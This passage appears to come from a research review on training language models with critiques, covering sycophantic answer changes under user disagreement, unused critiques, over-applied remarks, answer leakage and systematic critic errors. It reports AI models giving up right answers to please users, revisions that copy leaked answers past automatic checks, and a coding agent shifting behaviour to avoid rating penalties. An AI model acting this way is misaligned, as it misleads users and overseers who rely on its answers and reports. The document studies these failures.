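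If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it gives up, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The challenge helps only if the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it spoils. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%. The same calculation works for reviews. When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it corrected 9 of 48 wrong ones and spoiled 3 of 52 right ones, which also gives a threshold of about 76%. At those rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about three points. The rates may be better on easier questions. On a set where Qwen3-4B started at 86%, it lost only 3.6% of its right answers, and the threshold rose to 93%.

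*Not One Belief* (2026) found that merely telling models they were wrong made them give up right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. It used short factual questions, where further thought probably helps little if the model doesn't know the fact. Suggesting a specific wrong answer in the user's message had much more effect. Giving reasons for the wrong answer adds to the effect. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions with justifications written by a model reduced accuracy by 34% relative to its normal level, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of justification. The detail that makes a true critique more useful than a rating may therefore also make a false critique more harmful than a false rating.

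Newer commercial models differ widely in how they respond to disagreement. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had models track two counters through a series of updates and say whether one of them ended above or below a threshold, then replayed each conversation with and without a line of disagreement from the user. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

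The difference came from whether the models checked their work. Under most kinds of disagreement, Sonnet wrote out calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when there was no disagreement. At least 85% of the replies with calculations ended on the right side. Haiku often switched sides without calculating anything. Both models ran without their usual reasoning mode, and turning it on might have narrowed the gap.

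Making a model less likely to change its answers is a poor remedy, because it also corrects fewer of its mistakes. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, Lee altered its internal activations so that it would keep its answers. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same problem when users supply real evidence, and proposes measuring the two kinds of change separately. Letting the model reason worked better in Lee's tests, since it greatly increased corrections and had a much smaller effect on right answers.

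### Correct critiques that models don't use

Models also fail to benefit from correct critiques. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of critiques on problems they had answered wrongly. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the correct answer, any available worked solution and all earlier attempts. Its instructions were to explain the mistake without revealing the answer.

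The critiques helped a great deal. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 46.7% when told only that its answers were wrong. But every model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by applying all the sound feedback, the best models by 15% to 25% on AIME and 3% to 8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task and version, to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and it agreed with human annotators in 96% of the cases they checked. The researchers call this failure "resistance", which may be misleading because the category doesn't separate a model that ignores a critique from one that can't carry it out. In one task, models had to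 multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right. Even if a critic points to the wrong digit, the model still has to do the multiplication.

Some failures seem to come from models repeating rejected answers. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after reading that those options were wrong. Making the models' answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but didn't fully solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a model's confidence and its failure to improve, and different models failed to improve on different questions.

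Tanveer's results with Gemini, a newer model, suggest that models ignore critiques less often than they act on them and fail. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 41 wrong answers. It left nine of them unchanged, corrected nine, and replaced 23 with different wrong answers. Of 27 wrong answers critiqued by gpt-oss-20b, Gemini left three unchanged, corrected 12, and got 12 wrong again.

A model may be harder to correct when its answer includes written reasoning. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's answers with a wrong answer, either alone or with a full derivation that contained one error. The derivation reduced the effect of a user's objection by 29 or 41 percentage points, depending on the wording, though this reduction was less clear on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar pull towards the original attempt in their teacher model.

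If developers train only on revisions that pass a reliable check, an unused critique only wastes computation. Without such a check, the model trains on the 23 new wrong answers as well as the nine right ones.

### Remarks applied too widely

A model can also understand a remark but apply it in the wrong places. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 remarks that were meant to apply only in some situations. One was to give code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions. For each remark, GPT-4 wrote prompts where the remark applied and similar prompts where it didn't, such as a request to recommend a C++ library in the case of the Python remark. The researchers added unrelated prompts from an existing collection.

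The table shows how far Mistral 7B's answers changed in the direction of the remark on relevant prompts, and how much they changed in either direction on other prompts. A score of 1 is the largest possible change.

| Method | Relevant prompts (higher is better) | Other prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Remark kept in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
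| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

DPO changed answers more where the remark didn't apply than where it did. It was trained only on pairs from relevant prompts, so it had no examples of where the remark shouldn't apply. C3PO, the researchers' own method, adds training examples that pair the other prompts with the model's original answers. This removed most of the unwanted change but lost some of the effect on relevant prompts, compared with keeping the remark in the prompt.

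The scores for other prompts probably overstate the unwanted change for every method. They average the size of each change regardless of direction, so harmless random differences between two answers also raise the scores.

C3PO also relies on GPT-4 to determine where a remark applies. The researchers chose remarks with limited scope, and many specified that scope. When a remark doesn't, GPT-4 has to infer it, and C3PO then trains the model to apply the remark within limits that may be wrong.

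### Critiques that give away the answer

A critique that states the right answer lets the model succeed by copying that answer. Song and colleagues train a model's first answers on its successful second attempts, which also teaches the model whatever made those attempts succeed. Suppose a critique ends with the correct answer, "so the total should be 42". The model can keep its faulty reasoning and change only the last line. An automatic check of the final answer passes this revision, and training on it then makes the faulty reasoning more likely.

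Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong can still reveal the correct answer. On a four-option question, ruling out three options leaves only the correct one, and on a yes-or-no question one rejection is enough.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in full in a critique. This leaves intermediate steps in place, so a critique could still include the instruction to subtract 7 from 49. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a stricter filter in one version of its method. This filter drops the critic's entire comment on an error if the comment contains the reference answer and the student's solution doesn't.

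The same paper describes a useful set of controls. One version of the feedback contains the critique without the answer, another contains the answer without the critique, and a third contains only a statement that the solution has errors and a request to redo it. Comparing them can show how much a model gains from the explanation and how much from knowing the answer. This matters because much of the teacher's advantage in Hossain and colleagues' experiments came from knowing the final answer.

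Copying is unlikely to explain all the gains from critiques. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to match a copy of itself that had read either a step-by-step critique or the reference solution. Training with the critique gave accuracy 5.3 points higher than training with the solution and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. If copying were the main benefit, the solution should have worked at least as well, since it contains the whole answer. They found that the critique mainly changed the copy's predictions where the reasoning failed. But Maniparambil and colleagues found almost no difference between critiques and solutions in their training runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

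### Random and systematic errors

Errors do more damage when they repeat. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict one time in five, at random. If the learner in the 1,000-answer example submits the same answer 15 times and goes by the majority verdict, that verdict is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Random mistakes in critiques average out in the same way if the learner keeps getting new critiques.

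An error in a single general remark affects every answer the remark covers. If 100 answers are rated separately and each rating has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about ten ratings will be wrong, give or take three. If one remark covers all 100 answers and has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is still ten, but the feedback is wrong for either none of the answers or all of them. If it is wrong for all of them, training moves all 100 in the same wrong direction.

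More critiques help only if the critic doesn't keep making the same mistake. If a critic blames one correct step more often than the faulty one, this violates Xu and colleagues' assumption of unbiased feedback, and more critiques make the learner more confident in a false conclusion.

The assumption must hold for each answer separately. A critic who is right 98% of the time violates it if the errors all come from one kind of step that the critic always misjudges.

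The theory tolerates only very small violations. Suppose the critic blames the sound step 50.5% of the time and the faulty one otherwise. The true hypothesis then fits worse than the false one by Δ = 0.01. The learner can avoid discarding it by tolerating an extra loss of Δ per round, but it has to know roughly how large Δ is. With constants included, the term this adds to Xu and colleagues' regret bound is roughly

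2√(3 · dim_TE · Δ)

per round, where dim_TE is the transfer eluder dimension. For three steps with ten candidates each, the dimension is about 30, so the extra term is about 1.9. No learner can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing unless Δ is below about 0.003. Actual learners may cope with larger violations, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

Most measurements of false critiques can't show whether a critic repeats the same errors or makes different ones each time. Tanveer's reviewers judged each answer once, so the results don't show whether Gemini would reject the same 18 right answers again. Using critics from different model families can remove errors that only one of them makes. If Gemini had revised only the answers that both it and gpt-oss-20b rejected, 17 of the 18 false rejections would have disappeared, but so would at least 14 of the 41 correct ones.

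### Whether flaws disappear or move

If a critic always misses the same kind of flaw, training might remove only the flaws the critic detects, or it might teach the model to replace those with flaws the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce "new consistent biases" into training data, but they did not compare models trained with and without the critic's help. Song and colleagues measured accuracy and overall writing quality, which can improve under either outcome.

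When ratings could penalize Cursor's coding agent for risky edits but not for clarifying questions, the agent began asking questions instead of making those edits. Critiques might have exposed this sooner, but only if the critic had objected to the questions.

*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a similar case without training. Its model writes proofs for open mathematical problems and revises them after criticism. On one problem, a critic with memory of the earlier rounds accepted seven intermediate versions. A fresh critic rejected all seven, and human referees later judged the solution incomplete. The revisions may have answered the first critic's objections without closing the gap in the proof, or the first critic may have checked less carefully after seeing so many versions.

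None of these studies directly tests whether training on critiques replaces flaws the critic detects with flaws it misses. McAleese and colleagues' method of inserting known bugs suggests a way to test this. Researchers could build a critic that detects some kinds of bug and misses others, train a model on its critiques, and have people count both kinds in the model's programs before and after training. If the kinds the critic detects became rarer and the kinds it misses became more common, training would have replaced some detectable flaws with ones the critic misses.
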